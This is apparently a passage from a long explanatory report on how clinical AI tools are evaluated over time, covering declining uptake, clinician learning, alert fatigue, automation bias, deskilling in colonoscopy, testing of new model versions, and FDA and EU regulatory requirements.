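A randomised trial of a different tool, Epic's automatic summaries of patients' charts, found a similar decline over a longer period. According to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), Chin and colleagues followed 284 outpatient clinicians in 42 specialties for 90 days. They interacted with 21.5% of the summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third. The share of clinicians who used the tool at all in a month fell from 88.7% to 66.2%.

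Part of this decline came from clinicians who stopped using the tool, but the others also became more selective. If every clinician received about the same number of summaries, those still using the tool interacted with about 24% of theirs in the first month and 16% in the third.

Despite the decline, clinicians with access to the tool rated their workload 27 points lower on a 400-point scale and reported slightly less burnout than those without it. But they saved only 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, and 57.1% raised concerns about inaccuracies or other limitations. The lower burnout is odd, given that people mostly ignored the tool. Some may have read summaries without clicking on them, which a log might not record. Participants also knew whether they had the tool, so their ratings may partly reflect what they hoped it would do.

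Uptake can also rise over time. Requests for advice from the first version of AI Consult rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. A four-week study of that tool would have underestimated its later use, while a one-week study of SHAKED would have overestimated SHAKED's. To learn how many staff will keep using a tool, a hospital needs monthly figures until they level off. In the chart-summary trial, use had not levelled off by the third month.

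### Learning to use a tool

*Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline-based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026) surveyed doctors at three and six months, which is rare. A tumour board is a meeting of specialists who agree on a cancer patient's diagnosis and treatment. The researchers built a language-model system that applies cancer guidelines to a patient's data and gave it to 37 surgeons, gynaecologists and family doctors at general and rural hospitals, where such specialists are scarce. The doctors had two hours of training and then a month to practise.

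| Doctors' answers | Before the tool | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decision took 30 minutes or less | None | – | 67.7% |
| Tool good or very good for treatment planning | – | 82.8% | 97.1% |
| Tool good or very good for convenience | – | 54.2% | 94.1% |
| Positive about using it after the study | – | 54.3% | 54.7% |

The rise in convenience looks like learning, since a doctor who finds a system awkward at three months may well be used to it by six. But the doctors' willingness to continue barely changed, so inconvenience was evidently not what held back the other 45%. A study that measured only ease of use would have predicted much wider adoption.

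The faster decisions are harder to interpret because no comparable group of doctors worked without the tool. Over six months, the doctors may have become quicker anyway as they saw more cancer patients and grew more familiar with the guidelines. The before-and-after times also don't separate learning from the tool's immediate effect, since decisions may already have taken under 30 minutes in the first week.

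The doctors used the system for only 149 patients in the study, or about four each. Unless they also used it for other patients, they got very little practice in six months.

The same study shows that the length of patient follow-up matters, as well as how long doctors use a tool. Specialist boards working without the AI system had changed the diagnosis, the treatment plan or both for 13.1% of their patients after one month and 28.1% after six. For boards that used the system, the figures were 4.9% and 14.7%, so the gap widened from 8 to 13 percentage points. The account of the study's design doesn't mention random assignment, so the patients in the two groups may have differed. Even so, a one-month follow-up would have missed more than half of the changes in either group. Researchers therefore have to decide separately how long staff should use a tool and how long to follow each patient.

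### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in staff's response to alerts after they have received many of them, especially false ones. It is easy to confuse with good judgement, because response and override rates don't show which alerts staff ignored. Suppose staff respond to 74 alerts from the invented infection tool in the first month, including 14 of the 16 real ones, but to only 34 six months later. If those 34 still include 14 real infections, staff have learned to recognise false alarms. If they include only five, staff have become less responsive to real alerts as well as false ones, and nine more infected patients go without a response.

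Colonoscopy is a small example of the burden. Software can draw a box on the screen around a suspected growth while the doctor examines the bowel. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that false markings could be exhausting, and that some doctors found the software's sound signal especially disturbing but did not mind the box.

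Over time, staff at Penda's clinics left fewer red alerts unresolved while Penda was coaching them and speeding up the software. Penda had also made red alerts rarer by then. The cancer clinics limited the number of prompts from the start, and conversations about prognosis remained frequent for months. These results suggest that hospitals can limit alert fatigue, but neither study tested whether having fewer alerts caused the results.

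Ceccarelli and colleagues distinguished decision-support tools built into the clinical workflow from those that only delivered passive alerts. The trials they reviewed tested different tools for different conditions, so the results can't show that building an alert into the workflow keeps staff from tiring of it. Tuttle and colleagues reduced the number of alerts by silencing repeat sepsis alerts for eight hours, but the model's hourly predictions then became little better than chance.

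### Growing reliance

A clinician who has seen a tool give good advice a hundred times has less reason to check the next answer. Checking less saves time and does no harm while the tool is right, but automation bias makes the tool's errors more likely to reach the patient. The experiments on written cases measured this bias over an hour or a day, so they can't show whether it grows over months.

A more accurate tool gives less wrong advice, which makes it harder to detect whether clinicians follow such advice more often over time. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who were first right and then received wrong advice followed it in 35% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, researchers would need about 170 such cases in each period they compare. If 5% of all cases are of this kind, they would need about 3,300 cases per period. If only 1% are, they would need nearly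 17,000, and experts would have to find the wrong answers among them.

Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed SHAKED, worries that long use will weaken doctors' ability to decide for themselves. In the Hebrew news article *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes"; Shahaf, 2026), he compares it to the navigation app Waze, which he says has clearly made people worse at finding their way. He proposes leaving deliberate gaps in the system's reasoning for the doctor to complete. The article, which the website published in partnership with the hospital, reports no test of this idea. The gaps would also add work to a tool that doctors were already opening less often as their shifts went on. That decline in use may for now protect doctors from dependence more than the gaps would.

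### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. The usual quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reviews two randomised trials in which detection software raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

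Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors in Poland performed without the software, some before their clinics introduced it for routine use and some afterwards. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If about half of the examinations came from each period, the confidence interval for the fall is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, without adjusting for clustering by doctor. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

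A loss of this size could matter to a clinic that has the software in only some of its rooms. Suppose the software raises detection by 9 points when it is on, close to the smaller gain in the two trials, and unassisted detection falls by 6 points. The clinic then finds adenomas in more patients overall only if it uses the software in more than 40% of examinations.

It is less certain that the software caused the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautions that other factors might have influenced the result. A heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas, for example, could have lowered the rate. Sánchez concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such a loss of skill is.

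Pedersen and colleagues tested whether a loss persists once the software is gone. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while using it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
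|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors only while it was on. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a growth once the software was removed were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). That interval is compatible with a fall in the detection rate from 31.9% to 27% or a rise to 39%, so a modest loss or gain of skill remains possible. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

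The result for experienced doctors is more precise. Their rate fell by 1.1 points, and the interval, which ignores clustering, runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. This is reasonable evidence against a lasting loss as large as the 6 points in Poland, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

The studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the software is removed. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost vigilance more than skill. Doctors who are used to a box marking each growth may search less carefully on a day without one, and recover the habit once they know the software is gone permanently. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which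 doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used such software, fits this explanation. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, which had not improved their results, and so had no lost skill to recover.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without the software held steady after the software was introduced. But the study ran for three years, and doctors may improve over that time with or without the software, which could hide a loss of skill. The Norwegian study has the same weakness, since its inexperienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase.

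### Measuring change over time

The simplest way to study change over time is to measure the same clinicians repeatedly, so that differences between individuals don't look like changes over time. The analysis has to include everyone who started. Suppose five doctors use a tool for 80% of their patients and five use it for 20%, an average of 50%. If the second group stops using the tool, average use among the remaining users rises to 80%, although the average across all ten doctors has fallen to 40%.

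For learning, researchers should plot results against the number of cases each clinician has handled, because a month means hundreds of cases in an emergency department and perhaps one in a rural cancer clinic. In many tasks, time follows a learning curve of roughly this form:

Time for case *n* = time for the first case × *n*^(−*b*)

*b* measures how fast people learn. If each doubling of experience cuts a clinician's time per task by 20%, *b* is about 0.32. A task that takes 10 minutes the first time then takes 8 minutes on the second case, 6.4 on the fourth and 3.3 on the 32nd. After four cases, the average in the tumour board study, most of the improvement would still be to come. Researchers also need to score the quality of decisions as experience grows, since a clinician can speed up by checking less.

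Usage logs can help separate explanations for changes in use that a single average combines. For a tool like SHAKED, researchers could record each doctor's hour on shift, the week of the study and the number of patients waiting. Staggered shifts help because one doctor may be eight hours into a shift while another is only two hours in. If the first uses the tool less in the same crowded department, hours worked explain the difference better than crowding does.

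Researchers still need a comparison group, and a stepped-wedge trial can provide one for a while. When the last groups of cancer clinics received their prompts in week 17, the first groups had been using them for twelve weeks, so researchers could compare clinicians at different stages on the same date. The standard analysis assumes that a tool has its full effect from the first day. If the effect grows or fades, the estimate can be badly wrong unless researchers model time since adoption.

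Withdrawing the tool is the most direct test of skill, and how long the withdrawal should last depends on the question. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, doctors saw an AI reading of heart tracings only on alternating days. This design shows how doctors work without a tool they will have again the next day, as in Poland. A withdrawal of several months, as in Norway, shows what they can do once they have readjusted. Studies that alternate days also need to check for chance differences between patients. In the heart study, levels of a blood marker of heart strain differed significantly between days with and without the AI, so sicker patients may have arrived on one set of days.

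### How long a study must run

The necessary length depends less on the calendar than on how many informative cases accumulate. The case numbers below give an 80% chance of detecting the stated change, before any allowance for clustering:

| Process | What to measure | Rough minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Uptake per eligible case, by month | Until uptake has been level for about three months, so probably six months or more |
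| Learning | Time and decision quality, by case number | Dozens of cases per clinician: days in an emergency department, possibly years in a small clinic |
| Alert fatigue | Response to real and false alerts separately | About 80 real alerts per period to detect a fall in response from 80% to 60%, or some 4,900 patients with the infection alert |
| Growing reliance | How often clinicians follow wrong advice | About 170 informative errors per period to detect a rise from 35% to 50% |
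| Loss of skill | Performance without the tool | About 820 unassisted examinations per period to detect a fall like the Polish one |
| Changes to the work | A dated record of coaching, cut-offs and staffing | At least a year, to cover every season and some staff turnover |

A four-week study like SHAKED's can detect an early fall in use, and perhaps some learning, but it is too short to show whether doctors are losing skill.

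Loss of skill is the hardest process to study in a hospital that uses a tool for every patient, because nobody there works unassisted. The hospital would have to switch the tool off for some patients, which is difficult to justify if it clearly helps them. An easier alternative is to test staff on stored cases without the tool, once before it is introduced and every six months afterwards. Clinicians concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, so this would probably miss a loss of vigilance, but it could show whether they still know how to do the task.

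## How much testing does a tool need, and can testing keep up with new versions?

A study long enough to detect a loss of skill or a rare harm can outlast the software it tests. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software past US regulators, raises this objection in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It argues that a study done before release measures one version of a model in one group of patients, months before the product goes on sale. The dates of the AI Consult trial in Kenya illustrate the problem:

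| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind the tool |
| January 2025 | Penda introduced version 2 of the tool |
| April to July 2025 | The trial enrolled its patients |
| July to August 2025 | Other researchers in Kenya tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, on written cases |
| 2026 | The trial's results appeared |

The trial's results came at least 19 months after the model's release. By June 2026, Feng and colleagues were comparing clinical answers from GPT-5.5. A larger trial would have fallen further behind new versions. Detecting a 16% fall in treatment failures would have required 83,000 patients, and enrolling that many at the trial's pace would have taken two years.

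Waiting also harms patients if the tool works. The trial's best estimate was 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, withholding the tool from Penda's 400,000 patients for a year would lead to about 2,000 extra failures. But on the same scale, the trial's interval runs from 5,200 extra failures to 400 fewer, so a delay could harm patients or protect them. That uncertainty is the reason to run a trial, though patients in the comparison group will miss the benefit if the tool turns out to help.

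Handler acknowledges that newer models have replaced many of those in the studies her article covers. Even so, the network behind the yearly review wants the field to move more deliberately and to measure outcomes that matter in real care.

### What outlasts a model version

A trial tests the model together with the screen, the timing of the advice, the clinicians' workflow and the way they respond. Those other parts may change more slowly than the model. In the Kenyan trial, for instance, officers often failed to act fully on red alerts even though the advice was usually sound. A better model would not necessarily have changed that, so the finding is still useful to someone building a similar tool on a newer model.

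Interfaces can change quickly too, which weakens this defence of trials. Penda replaced its request button with automatic signals after 11 months, and the published studies of both versions describe the same model, GPT-4o. Clinicians' responses also depend partly on the model. Staff may take a new version's warnings more seriously if it raises fewer false alarms, and may find its mistakes harder to reject if it writes more persuasive explanations. Researchers therefore can't assume that the response they measured with one model will carry over to the next.

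Another defence is that a better model does not help if clinicians do not use it. If they open a tool for 30% of their patients, raising its accuracy from 80% to 90% increases the share of patients for whom they see correct advice only from 24% to 27%. Doubling the use of the old model would raise that share to 48%. When uptake is low, studying why clinicians ignore a tool could be more useful than upgrading it.

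But uptake also depends on quality. Most clinicians in the trial of Epic's chart summaries raised concerns about inaccuracies or other limitations, and a more accurate version might win some of them back. The argument also doesn't apply to alerts that appear without a request. A new version may also do a different job. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes software that could manage a patient's blood thinners by retrieving guidelines, assessing bleeding risk, checking for drug interactions and recommending monitoring. A trial of a chat assistant would reveal little about how clinicians supervise such a system.

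A disappointing trial of an old version therefore doesn't prove that its successor is useless, but a developer who expects better results should explain why. If officers in the old trial ignored sound advice, for example, the developer should explain why they would follow the new version's advice, and test that explanation. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss every negative trial by pointing to the next release.

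### Ways to test a tool that keeps changing

Re-running the same offline tests on every version takes the least work. Many tools depend on a model that another company hosts and can change without warning. In 2024 Innolitics asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whether repeating a test every night would be enough to catch such a change. Nightly tests could also catch faults outside the model, like the switch in image format that broke the kidney model in Toronto, if the test cases pass through the same software as real patients' data.

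An average score is not enough to compare a new version of a tool with the old one. Suppose each version gets 10 of 500 test cases wrong, with no overlap between the two sets of errors. Both score 98%, but the new version fails on ten cases that clinicians have learned to trust the tool with, and some of those failures could be dangerous. Testers should therefore list the new errors and have a clinician review each one. They also need to keep some test cases private, because public ones may have been in the model's training data. Even then, re-running the tests doesn't show how clinicians will respond to the new version.

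Researchers can also design a trial that allows planned updates. Some drug trials already change along the way, such as Britain's RECOVERY trial, which added and dropped Covid-19 treatments while it was under way. For software, the protocol would state when updates may happen and which tests a new version must pass first. The researchers would then compare patients under each version with control patients from the same months. Penda's 2025 comparison included an unplanned update, because Penda rebuilt the slow software during the study, and the researchers reported the first month separately.

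The overall result of such a trial shows whether it helps to have the tool and keep it up to date, which is close to what a hospital buys. The trial is much less informative about any single version. If three versions each cover a third of the patients, the confidence interval for each one is about 1.7 times as wide as the interval for the whole trial.

A third approach is to keep randomising after the trial ends. The record system could leave the tool switched off for a small random share of clinicians and track outcomes from routine records. With a tenth of patients in the comparison group instead of half, a study needs about 2.8 times as many patients in total. Detecting the 16% fall in treatment failures would take about 230,000 patients, before allowing for larger clusters, and Penda sees that many in about seven months. About 23,000 of them would go without the tool, compared with 41,500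 in an evenly split trial.

If the tool has already proved useful, the clinics could randomise clinicians between the old version and the new one, so that every clinician still has the tool. But the difference between versions is probably smaller than the difference between having the tool and not having it. If it were half as large, an evenly split comparison would need about 332,000 patients, or ten months at Penda, and another version might arrive before it finished. Process measures such as prescribing errors would give a faster but less direct answer. Either way, patients or an ethics committee would have to accept permanent randomisation, and clinicians who change groups would keep habits from their previous group.

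The last option is to release the tool and monitor it. Dinc and Ardic recommend tracking the number of alerts, how often staff override them, declines in performance and differences between patient groups. Monitoring covers the current version in real use, but it can be slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 5%, reviewers would need to check about 590 answers from before the change and 590 from after it. At 100 answers a month, collecting the second batch would take about six months, and patients would be exposed to the worse version throughout. Without a comparison group, monitoring also can't show whether patients do better with the tool than without it.

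### What the FDA asks for

In the US, the FDA oversees software only if the law counts it as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January 2026, decision support falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
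- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Image-reading tools fail the first condition. A sepsis alarm fails the third or fourth, because it gives a specific, time-critical output. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from a few routine measurements. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the agency would oversee it. Software that only displays or prints medical information doesn't count as decision support.

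The fourth condition depends on how clinicians behave. The FDA recognises automation bias and says that urgency makes it worse, so it keeps time-critical software under oversight. For other software, it recommends that developers explain the tool's purpose, inputs, method and validation in plain language, and says they may need usability testing "in some cases". But clinicians may not check the explanation, and in the dermatology experiment, citing sources did not reliably protect physicians from wrong advice. A small experiment with planted errors would show whether users review a tool's reasoning, and the FDA could reasonably ask for one before treating the tool as exempt.

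On 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Handler sees the agency's recent changes as shifting responsibility to developers and health systems.

Even software that counts as a device does not always need a study of clinicians using it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them by a route that requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route compares two devices rather than clinicians working with and without the new one. The FDA does ask some manufacturers for tests with users. RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* describes how a company decides whether to submit them,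 based on the interface's history, complexity and existing safeguards. These tests check for operating mistakes that could cause harm, and would not show whether a diagnosis improved.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The FDA handles frequent updates mainly through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, assess their effects, and explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them.

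Under the December 2024 text of the guidance, which the FDA has since reissued, the changes should be few and specific, and the company has to set the criteria for passing each test in advance. A company might retrain an image reader on new data, add a new make of scanner, or extend the tool to a group of patients for whom it previously had too little data. The device has to keep the same intended use. Where relevant, the plan also covers training for users and monitoring in real care.

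Such a plan suits an alert that a hospital retrains every year on its own patients. It is harder to write for a tool that uses another developer's language model, because the manufacturer can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. The manufacturer can specify the tests that any replacement must pass, but those would mostly be offline tests, so an update allowed under the plan could change how clinicians respond to the tool without anyone measuring it.

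In August 2026 the FDA asked for ideas on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use models such as LLMs. The FDA says the paper is not guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model, and formal policy may be months or years away. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

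Innolitics describes a two-stage assessment in the paper. A company would first test the device offline on abilities such as recognising emergencies, calculating doses and expressing uncertainty. It would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways: tests on past patients' data, a silent trial (which the FDA calls shadow deployment), sessions with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study, which is the only one of the five that would normally show how clinicians use the tool while caring for patients. A device could therefore pass without anyone measuring that.

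The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly favours this trade because it would save companies money and give the FDA more data. The argument is reasonable for tools whose mistakes are easy to spot and reverse, but weak for rare, severe harms, which monitoring detects only after patients have suffered them. The FDA would need the power to make companies keep monitoring and to act on the results, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests this may require new legal authority.

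### What the EU asks for

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, although some older products have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in the highest, class III, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Every manufacturer has to evaluate clinical data on its device and keep collecting data after sale. Manufacturers of class III devices generally have to run a clinical investigation, which is a study in people, but those of lower-class devices can often rely on existing data.

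The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, adds requirements for medical devices that contain AI and need an outside assessment. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, and must monitor them after sale. As with the FDA's change plans, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes the developer specified at the first one. These requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

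The two EU laws and the FDA's texts contain no general requirement to compare clinicians who have a tool with those who don't. A company may still have to run such a study for a high-risk product, but many tools can legally reach clinicians without one.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

Under the approach in the FDA's discussion paper, software would need more evidence the more independently it acts and the more harm a wrong output could do. In two of the paper's examples, cited by Innolitics, software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection would need less evidence than software that by itself starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

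The two axes are a good starting point, but they leave out the number of patients. Suppose a new version causes one extra serious error per 10,000 patients. A clinic with 5,000 patients a year would expect one extra error every two years and would probably never link it to the software. A tool used for 5 million patients a year would be expected to cause 500 a year. A widely used tool therefore deserves more testing than a local one that does the same job, and its developer can more easily afford it.

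Here is one way to apply this to three tools:

| Tool | Before routine use | When the version changes |
|---|---|---|
| Record display | Check values against the source record, then compare clinicians' decisions with the display and with the usual record | Repeat the check of values, and test with a few clinicians if the layout has changed |
| Note checker | Offline tests, an experiment with planted errors, a silent trial, then a cluster-randomised trial | Repeat the offline tests, then randomise clinicians between the old and new versions |
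| Alert that triggers treatment | Offline tests, a silent trial, then a randomised trial large enough to measure patient outcomes and harms | Run the new version silently, then introduce it in random order with a rule for stopping |

A tool that only displays the patient's record gives no advice, so its main dangers are wrong, missing or misleading information. If testers compare 3,000 displayed values with the source record and find no mismatch, the true error rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. An experiment with a few dozen clinicians can then show whether the layout leads them to wrong decisions. Delaying a display for a trial that measures deaths would rarely be worthwhile unless the developer claims that it saves lives or clinicians will use it for high-risk decisions, such as setting doses in intensive care.

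A note checker like AI Consult needs more evidence because it can talk a clinician out of a correct decision. But the clinician still has time to reject its advice, so a developer could reasonably release it after one good trial that finds better prescribing and no sign of serious harm, and then study patient outcomes in a continuing randomised comparison. Running a full trial for every new model would be excessive. But if a new version raises far more alerts, or staff accept them at a very different rate, the old trial is no longer a good guide to its effects.

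An alert that triggers treatment needs the strongest evidence, because a false alarm leads to unnecessary treatment unless someone stops it. If the invented infection alert ordered antibiotics automatically, 98 of every 1,000 patients would receive a drug they didn't need. Of the 16 infected patients it flagged, clinicians might have treated 12 promptly anyway, so only four would get earlier treatment. Whether four faster treatments justify 98 needless ones depends on how dangerous the infection and the drug are, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Even a small change to the alert's cut-off would alter both numbers, so the hospital should test the changed alert again as a new version.
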